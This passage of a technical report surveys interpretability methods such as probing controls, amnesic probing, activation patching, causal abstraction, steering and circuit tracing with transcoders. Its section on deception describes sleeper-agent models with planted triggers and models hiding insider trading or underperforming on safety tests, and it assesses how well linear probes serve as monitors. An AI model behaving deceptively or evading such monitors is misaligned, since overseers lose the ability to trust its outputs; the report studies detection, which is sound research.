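All three probes read parts of speech equally well, but the large one can learn almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

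But low selectivity doesn't prove that a property is missing. The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations contain the word's identity, which helps a probe predict random tags, contrary to the control's assumption. The control therefore partly measures how easily the probe can read that identity.

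Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which penalizes the probe for complexity as well as for mistakes.

A control also has to rule out the specific shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This shows that the probes detect more than position, but not whether the model uses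 that extra information.

### Taking the property away

One way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove the property and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, removed the directions it used, and repeated the process on what remained until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the resulting activations to BERT's final step, which predicts the word.

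Removing anything from an activation may do damage, so the result was compared with that of removing the same number of random directions. BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
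| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Parts of speech clearly matter here. Phrase boundaries are easy to read with a probe, but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to the damage caused by removing a property, although six properties are too few to say much about probes in general.

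The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because an activation in this version of BERT has 768 entries and removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step. Word accuracy recovered fully or almost fully for the other properties but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had removed other information too in that case.

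"Unused" is also too strong for phrase boundaries. For the results in the table, BERT's input included the word it was predicting, whereas in training that word is usually hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases end had a small effect, lowering accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% when they removed random directions. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but no longer need them by the last one.

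### Why one direction isn't enough

Many researchers take a shortcut and remove only the direction that a single probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how this can mislead them, using an activation of two numbers that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). If a researcher sets the first number to zero, a probe that reads it stops working, but a new probe can read y from the second. If later layers read only the second number, the model's performance doesn't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model never needed y. If they read only the first, performance collapses. The collapse shows that the model relies on that copy, but not that the experiment removed y, which the second number still stores.

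Jiang found this in small models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed one direction, a newly trained probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. On the bracket task, the model lost nearly a third of its accuracy after the removal, but depth could still be decoded with a new probe as well as before.

Removing directions until no linear probe worked, as in amnesic probing, had a much larger effect than removing just one. In a Mamba language model fine-tuned to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones, removing one direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing them all destroyed nearly all of it. In two pretrained models, full removal lowered accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by under 3%. The property was also easiest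 to read several layers after the one where removing a single direction did the most damage, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to where a model uses a property.

Fully removing a property can also remove others that correlate with it, and linear probes can't detect whether a nonlinear copy of the original property remains.

### Changing behaviour through a dormant pathway

Instead of deleting information, a researcher can copy it from one run of the model to another. This is activation patching: save an activation while the model processes input A, then insert it while the model processes input B. To copy only what lies along a direction v of length one, the formula is

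patched activation = x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the output can change as expected even if v is not where the model stores the information.

Their example comes down to two numbers. Consider a model that returns its input, so that 1 gives 1 and 5 gives 5. One component of the model has the activation (input, 0). Nothing reads the first number. The model does read the second, but it is always zero. The input reaches the output by another route:

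output = input + 2 × second number

We now patch from input 5 into input 1 along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71). The activations are (5, 0) for input 5 and (1, 0) for input 1, so v · x is 3.54 and 0.71 respectively. Multiplying the difference, 2.83, by v gives (2, 2). Adding this to (1, 0) gives a patched activation of (3, 2), and the output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

Copying the *whole* activation, (5, 0), leaves the output at 1, because this component normally contributes nothing. The diagonal appears to carry the input because of how the patch works. The inputs' activations differ only in the first number, which doesn't affect the output. Patching along the diagonal turns that difference into a change in the second number, which can affect the output, and so opens a pathway that the model doesn't use.

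A researcher is unlikely to choose such a direction by accident, but training can find one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output, and a dormant pathway meets that goal as well as a real one. There is also plenty of room for dormant pathways, since an MLP in GPT-2 small compresses 3,072 internal numbers into 768, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on its output.

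Makelov and colleagues tested this with unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go shopping and the sentence ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention in layers 7 and 8 passes on which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues measured how much of GPT-2's preference for the right name disappeared when they patched in the opposite order of names. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

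| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| A trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching along one direction in the MLP had far more effect than patching the whole MLP, as in the example. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its ineffective part, and it agreed with what researchers already knew about the circuit. So patching along a direction can give a sound result, but the change in output alone doesn't show whether it has.

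### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard the results as ordinary facts about how networks store information. They also say that a search has found nothing if its direction flips only 4.2% of answers, and that DAS routinely does much better when there is something to find. It reached 70% in the residual stream in their own tests. The other measure, which tracks how much of the model's preference is removed, can mislead, because moving a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as removing half of the preference but changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so three with this effect would together change the answer.

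A second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is more open to criticism because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this training may only have found a direction that produces the other fact's answer, and that the direction probably wouldn't work for any other pair.

They also argue that the test in the table, which removes a direction's ineffective part, would reject a good direction. In the full version of Makelov and colleagues' example, a third number carries the input to the output. Patching along it changes the output from 1 to 5, but after trimming, Wu and colleagues get only 1.8. The patching formula needs a direction of length one, and the trimmed direction has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling it to make the result worse, but rescaling brings the output to 5, so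 the good direction passes. The bad direction passes too. The network has only one output, so trimming turns both into the same direction, and the example can't show whether the test works. If we apply the test to the two-number component alone, as Makelov and colleagues did with one MLP, it correctly rejects the diagonal.

Wu and colleagues are right that later steps can ignore part of a genuine direction, so a weaker effect after removing that part does not prove that there is a dormant pathway. The best evidence for a dormant pathway in GPT-2 is that patching the whole MLP had no useful effect. But the MLP might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to occur in as many layers as their results would require.

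Changing a model's activations and seeing its output change supports a fairly narrow claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations in a layer predict refusal, refusal can be read from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards).

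### When a network matches any algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a whole algorithm. The researcher looks for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the outputs agree. The share of cases in which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses linear maps, but a network might encode a variable nonlinearly, so it seems reasonable to allow more flexible maps too.

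In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that almost any network matches almost any algorithm if there are no restrictions on the map. For example, suppose a second version of the customs network has memorised a decision for each city and has no internal record of countries. The proposed algorithm looks up the country and then checks whether it is in the EU. A flexible map could contain a table that assigns Zurich's activation to Switzerland and Rome's to Italy. To change the country from Switzerland to Italy, the map replaces Zurich's activation with Rome's. The network then decides that the parcel needs no form, as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm gets a perfect score even though all the information about countries is in the map and none is in the network.

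The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs have different activations in every layer, that each layer can lead to any possible output, and that the network and the algorithm give the same answers on the task. The first assumption holds in the example because every city has its own activation. If two cities had the same activation, no map could separate them. In experiments, Sutter and colleagues found maps with perfect scores even for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

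Requiring linear maps removes most of this freedom. A linear map can't store an arbitrary table for far more cities than the activation has entries. If the map also works for cities the researcher left out of the fitting, the network probably does arrange its activations by country. But the researcher imposes the linearity requirement, and the network's own encoding may not be linear. If it isn't, the search may miss a variable that the network uses. Linear maps can also find dormant pathways, since the misleading patch in GPT-2 used a single direction.

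### Deception on new data

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe reads. A probe used as a monitor only needs to raise the alarm at the right time, so the main question is whether it still works on data unlike its training examples.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. MacDiarmid's team asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no" themselves, and used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as a probe. The probe detected triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, even though it was built without examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The team explains that triggered and untriggered activations were so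 far apart that many directions would have separated them. Deception that nobody deliberately trained into a model might be much harder to detect.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on simple material, including pairs of prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on different, more realistic situations, such as a model hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses.

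The probe generalises impressively, but a 1% false alarm rate is high if deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, the probe would flag about 100 honest responses for each deceptive one. The researchers concluded that performance was not yet good enough for a robust defence.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), a broader test, gave less favourable results. It contains about 73,000 lies and honest answers from four models, in seven datasets that vary in why the model lies and what it lies about. The detection methods tested, including probes, consistently missed certain kinds of lie. They did especially badly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal whether the model lied, which is when looking inside the model would be most useful.

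Deception probes are also hard to test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples a fair test needs, which are ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement isn't enough to show deception, because the model may be mistaken or playing a part that the prompt assigned to it. When researchers tell a model to lie, they know the statement is false, but a probe may learn to recognise the instruction instead of an intention to mislead. A high score on such data could then be very weak evidence that the probe would catch a model that deceives without being told to.

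### Probes against dictionaries

SAEs might seem to have an advantage on new data, because a latent that represents harmful intent itself should be less likely than a freely trained probe to rely on coincidental patterns in the training examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in March 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts.

Ordinary linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect, including on kinds of data absent from their training data. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data well. A probe using about 20 latents did well on prompts similar to the training data but clearly worse on new kinds. Training the SAE on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team gave SAE research a lower priority afterwards.

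When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, the probes also did worse on new data than those trained on the original activations. The reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent that a linear probe could read from the originals, so the weakness wasn't only in choosing the right latents.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with simpler methods on 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which SAEs ought to help: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. SAE latents also helped reveal mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simpler methods could do this too.

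These tests suit probes, because the researchers already knew what to look for and had labels for it. The results are good evidence against using SAEs as detectors in such cases. They don't show that the latents misdescribe the model, since a latent could be accurate and still be a poor match for a concept that people chose. A probe's success at detecting harmful intent also doesn't show that the model uses that information.

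### Steering

Steering comes closer to testing what a model uses, because researchers change the model's activations and look at the resulting text. *AxBench* (2025) compares ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. A language model scores each text 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The benchmark combines the scores with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs did worse than several simple methods. In a separate test of detecting concepts, SAEs also weren't competitive with the best methods, which included taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept.

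Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the labels were partly at fault. *AxBench* had relied on automatically written descriptions of latents. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents in Gemma 2 9B's SAEs to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas *AxBench* had used one setting for all.

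With these changes, SAEs scored about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but prompting still did better. On the concept rating alone, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed. Randomly chosen latents with their original descriptions still did about as badly as *AxBench* had reported. Leaving out the step that selected latents for their effect on the model's output made little difference. So latents that matched a topic in text the model read usually also made it write about that topic, which is good evidence that the model's output depends on those directions.

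The comparison with LoRA is less convincing because the LoRA score comes from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting improved on the new topics, probably because short tags such as "baseball" are easier to follow. LoRA might have improved too. The SAE also benefited from labelled data and from the selection of only its best latents. A fair test would train LoRA and the simpler methods on the same tags, and tune the strength of each method for every topic.

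## Do circuit diagrams show the steps the model takes?

Steering can show that a latent affects a model's output, but not the steps in between. To find those steps, researchers draw attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another on a single prompt. But these graphs describe a replacement model, which can reach the same answer as the original model through different steps.

### Replacing the MLPs

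*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* explains that SAE latents are hard to trace from one layer to the next because each one usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the whole MLP, so researchers can calculate one latent's influence on another directly from the weights.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its latents reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ:

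a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, E(ℓ) is the encoder and a(ℓ) lists the latents' activities. JumpReLU is a ReLU that also turns small positive values into zero. Each layer's latents have a separate decoder for every layer they write to, so D(2→5) carries latents from layer 2 to layer 5. The sum ŷ(ℓ) is the CLT's prediction of y(ℓ), the MLP's real output. Training minimises

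loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over latents. For each latent, a is its activity and d is its decoder vectors joined end to end. The researchers choose the constants λ and c. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active latent adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of active latents than the penalty in a standard SAE, which sums their activity.

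Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million latents, used an average of 88 per token, and had a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, used an average of 235 per token, and had a normalised error of 21.7%.

When a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the resulting replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text because the researchers kept only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Still, tracing the replacement's steps on the other half would not explain the original's answers, because the replacement gave different ones.

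### From one prompt to a graph

To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model. They record how much the CLT's output differs from the MLP's at every layer and token, and add these errors back as fixed numbers. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the divisors used in the model's rescaling step. The local model's output then matches the original model's exactly. Adding the errors back would produce this match with any CLT, however poor, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is accurate.

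The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the likely output tokens. An edge from latent s to latent t has the value

edge = activity of s × weight from s to t

The weight measures how strongly the decoders of s push along the encoder direction of t, over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention. With everything else frozen, JumpReLU is the only nonlinearity, so a latent's incoming edges add up to its input. In an invented example, a "basketball" latent receives 3 from a "Michael Jordan" latent, 1.5 from a "sport" latent and 0.5 from an error node, for a total of 5. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

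Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of each edge and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + …

Researchers prune a circuit diagram by keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence that remains after the first cut. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes, and the diagram explains 20% less of the behaviour. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default pruning setting left 55 nodes, a looser one left 236 and a stricter one left 27.

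Finally, people label the latents and group similar ones into "supernodes". The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked in every case. The published diagrams, which usually show only the most interesting groups, therefore depend on human judgement as well as on the CLT.

Circuit diagrams can be easy to follow. In the diagram for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit of the answer, 5, while others estimate the answer's size. Together they give 95.

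### Testing the arrows

A graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses about the original model. They test these by changing latents in the original and checking whether later latents and the output respond as the graph predicts. When they reversed the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6, the path for the last digit weakened, the estimate of the size was mostly unchanged, and Haiku answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. But reversing the latents for 9 gave 91, whereas using the remaining 6 twice would have given 92.

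Some of these results are close to guaranteed because, with attention frozen, the graph and the experiment calculate a direct edge from the same weights. Effects one step later are a more informative test. If the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, inhibiting A should also weaken C.

Across 20 prompts, the researchers switched off every latent in the graph and measured how the later ones changed. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, which is reasonably good.

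They also made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and larger CLTs did slightly worse. This is a serious limitation for graphs whose paths cross many layers.

The tests of individual diagrams were also easy to pass. The researchers usually changed a whole supernode at once, tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They often had to push latents well below zero to change the output. The tests support the broad outline of these diagrams much better than they support any single arrow.

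### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention removes part of the explanation. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". But it doesn't show how the model found that word, which involves locating what followed the earlier "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B, without showing how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025) later described a way to include attention patterns.

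Large errors can also hide why a model responded as it did. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the cause of the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They point out that the CLT was likely to do badly because the prompt was unlike typical text. Attempts to get round a model's safeguards are often unusual too, so graphs may be least informative on some of the prompts that matter most for safety.

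Graphs also show only active latents, although an answer can depend on a latent being inactive. In Haiku, latents for familiar people and facts suppress latents for being unable to answer. To explain why Haiku made something up, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" latents stayed off, but the graph omits them by default.

In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind reproduced the method on open models. They recovered many of the original findings, but in many cases they found too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. They compare a graph to an execution trace, because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general.

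The same report gives evidence that transcoders lose geometric structure. Other research suggests that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs instead show "lookup table" latents for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. As with the dictionaries that cut a curve into pieces, each latent may be accurate while the list omits the rule that connects them.

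### Why computation is harder to describe

Olah thinks that researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what the activations contain. He thinks that if its latents are readable and reconstruct the activations well, they may be awkward units but won't mislead anyone about the contents. A transcoder also has to describe how the model gets from one activation to the next. It can be readable and accurate on ordinary text while using a different procedure from the model's, which may give different results on unfamiliar inputs. Transcoders do carry this additional risk, though Olah's view is a little generous to SAEs because absorption changes what a latent means.

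In Olah's absolute-value experiment, described at the start of this report, a transcoder memorised a repeated input that the layer itself processed like any other. Olah found that how much it memorised depended on the product of the input's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

The outputs alone don't reveal the mistake, but small changes to the input do. The repeated input has ones in its first three places. In the real layer, raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 raises the first output to 1.1 and leaves the others alone. A simplified version of the memorising latent adds this amount to each of the first three outputs:

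ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

For the repeated input, this equals 1, so all three outputs are correct. But when the first input rises to 1.1, this also rises to 1.1, and all three outputs rise together.

A table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input is called the Jacobian. Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output, by adding this penalty to the loss:

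‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

Calculating the full table would take a great deal of computation, so training instead compares how the two respond to a change in a random direction. In the toy model, this removed the memorising latent but left some of the others slightly distorted.

Jacobian matching also has problems. A transcoder might improve the match artificially by learning latents with large weights and very high thresholds, which change the Jacobian while adding little activity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the model stores a feature across ten neurons that also serve other features, the layer's Jacobian will contain traces of the other features, which a clean description should leave out.

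In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of real transcoders with those of the 18-layer model's own layers. The match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew, although larger dictionaries are normally expected to be better. When they replaced the latents with small linear transformations that switch on and off, the Jacobians matched substantially better at the same L0. The work is preliminary, and the role of some transformations was hard to interpret.

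In Olah's terms, the lookup tables for addition may be faithful but not simple. The memorising latent isn't faithful, and readers couldn't correct that by putting in more effort.

### Two steps that become one

CLTs can go wrong in a further way because their latents can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a network that the researchers built by hand to compute

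(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are 1 while b and d are −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1, so the expression is true. If d changes to 1, g drops to 0 and so does i. The second layer uses only e, f, g and h.

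The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents available at each layer. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer latents, and none of its second-layer latents was ever active. Four of the eight corresponded to the four inputs that make the expression true, and the other four cancelled values that should be zero.

The trained latents are rather messy, but a simpler latent shows how the shortcut can work:

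ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

This equals 4 − 3 = 1 for the input above and 0 for each of the other 15 inputs. Three similar latents with some of the signs reversed cover the remaining true cases. If all four latents write directly to the second layer's output, they produce i without using e, f, g or h.

A graph drawn from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would replace the network's two-step calculation with a single step from the inputs to the answer. In the real network, cutting the connection between the two layers stops the calculation from working. Separate transcoders for each layer found both steps, with the second reading only from e, f, g and h.

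Letting the CLT skip layers is useful because models often strengthen the same feature over many layers, and a per-layer transcoder then has a similar latent at each one. For the prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen latents. The CLT merged them into latents at the first layer. The average path for this prompt was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, which makes the CLT's graph much easier to read.

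But Ameisen and colleagues also saw that in the per-layer version, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforce each other. The CLT's graph doesn't show this exchange. They write that if it also happens in the model, the CLT is unfaithful. Merging layers that only repeat a feature is harmless, but the graph becomes misleading if a later layer turns the feature into something new.

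### Why extra decoders cost little

The CLT's loss encourages the shortcut because it penalizes one latent that writes to several layers less than several latents that each write to one. Suppose c is 1, each active latent has an activity of 1, and each decoder vector has length 1. Two latents that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52. A single latent that writes to both layers has a joined decoder of length √2, so its penalty is tanh(√2), or about 0.89. With nine layers, the penalty is about 6.85 for nine latents and just under 1 for a single latent that writes to all nine.

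A latent that is already active in the first layer can therefore write to later layers with little increase in the sparsity penalty. A TopK CLT limits only the number of active latents, so the additional decoders don't count toward the limit.

One possible fix is to penalise the length of each decoder separately, so that joining them no longer lowers the penalty. The researchers hadn't trained a CLT this way. A reader who had tried something similar for Qwen 3 reported little difference in how active latents were distributed across layers. Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, for example five. This would reduce the computation needed for training and prevent the longest jumps, but a two-step calculation in neighbouring layers could still collapse into one step.

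### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If real CLTs take such shortcuts, their early layers should do a disproportionate share of the computation. The researchers trained a CLT for GPT-2 small with about 10,000 latents per layer. The first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders with closely matched training had similar numbers of active latents across layers.

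They then compared existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B on memorised passages, handwritten prompts and text from the internet. With per-layer transcoders, each layer contributed a similar amount to the most likely output. With the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

Both results match the theory's predictions, but they don't establish that the CLTs are wrong. A CLT is supposed to represent a repeated feature once, at an early layer, so it would shift activity to earlier layers even if it never skipped a real step. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders from different developers, so some of the gap may come from differences in training.

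### Opposite accounts of a software licence

A more specific case is the MIT licence, a standard text found in much open-source software. It permits people to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with almost complete confidence, and the two kinds of transcoder give very different explanations of this prediction.

In the per-layer graph, two groups of late latents combine to produce the word. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The researchers interpret this as general knowledge of grammar plus a small amount of memorisation.

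The CLT's graph also has a latent for "sell", but none for lists of verbs. Its connections lead mostly to latents in the first two layers, which identify particular tokens or are active on almost everything. If this graph is right, the model memorised the licence. The two accounts lead to different predictions about a reworded licence, since a model that relies on grammar should handle the changes much better than one that memorised the text.

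The verb latents seem to be general. They were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them moderately made Gemma output "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence with a similar list, the same change produced words such as "publishing" and "printing".

This evidence favours the per-layer account but doesn't settle the matter. The researchers acknowledge that the model may use a shallow lookup, in which case the intermediate step is an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. Steering shows that the verb direction can change the output, but it doesn't show that Gemma needs that direction to complete a text that appeared thousands of times in its training data. A stronger test would remove only the information passing from the early layers to the verb latents and check whether Gemma still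 predicts "sell". That was easy in the XOR network, where every value has its own direction, but it is much harder in Gemma.

### Does the route matter if the answers agree?

One reader of this work argued that unfaithful steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the XOR network on values other than 1 and −1. The simplified shortcut fails such a test when a is 1.5, b is −1.5, and c and d are both 0. The network then computes e = 2 and i = 1, but all four shortcut latents give 0.

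One of the researchers agreed that the test was interesting, but replied that two procedures can give the same output for every input and still be different. This is true by definition, but whether the difference matters depends on the purpose. It matters to someone who wants to change an intermediate result or check whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal steps, but not to someone who only wants to predict answers.

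Another reader suggested that the CLT had merely missed a feature in the middle layers in the licence case. The researcher agreed but said this was the point of the work, since the sparsity penalty pushes CLTs toward missing such features. The tanh calculation supports that reply, though it doesn't show how often this effect is strong enough to matter in a large model.

### When many circuits are valid

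More than one circuit may pass the same tests of whether it matches the model's real steps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. They defined a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons and connections, and called it perfect if it gave all the right answers with everything else removed.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and found 85 perfect circuits in it. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. They found about 536 valid interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

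Working in the other direction gave a similar result. The researchers started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where changing an intermediate value had the predicted effect. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and together they could be matched to the network in 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

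These counts exaggerate how many different explanations there are. The XOR network has only 18 connections, so its 85 circuits must overlap heavily. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which constrain an explanation very little. Transcoders are more tightly constrained because they have to match every layer, but the CLT for the hand-built network did so and still took one step instead of two.

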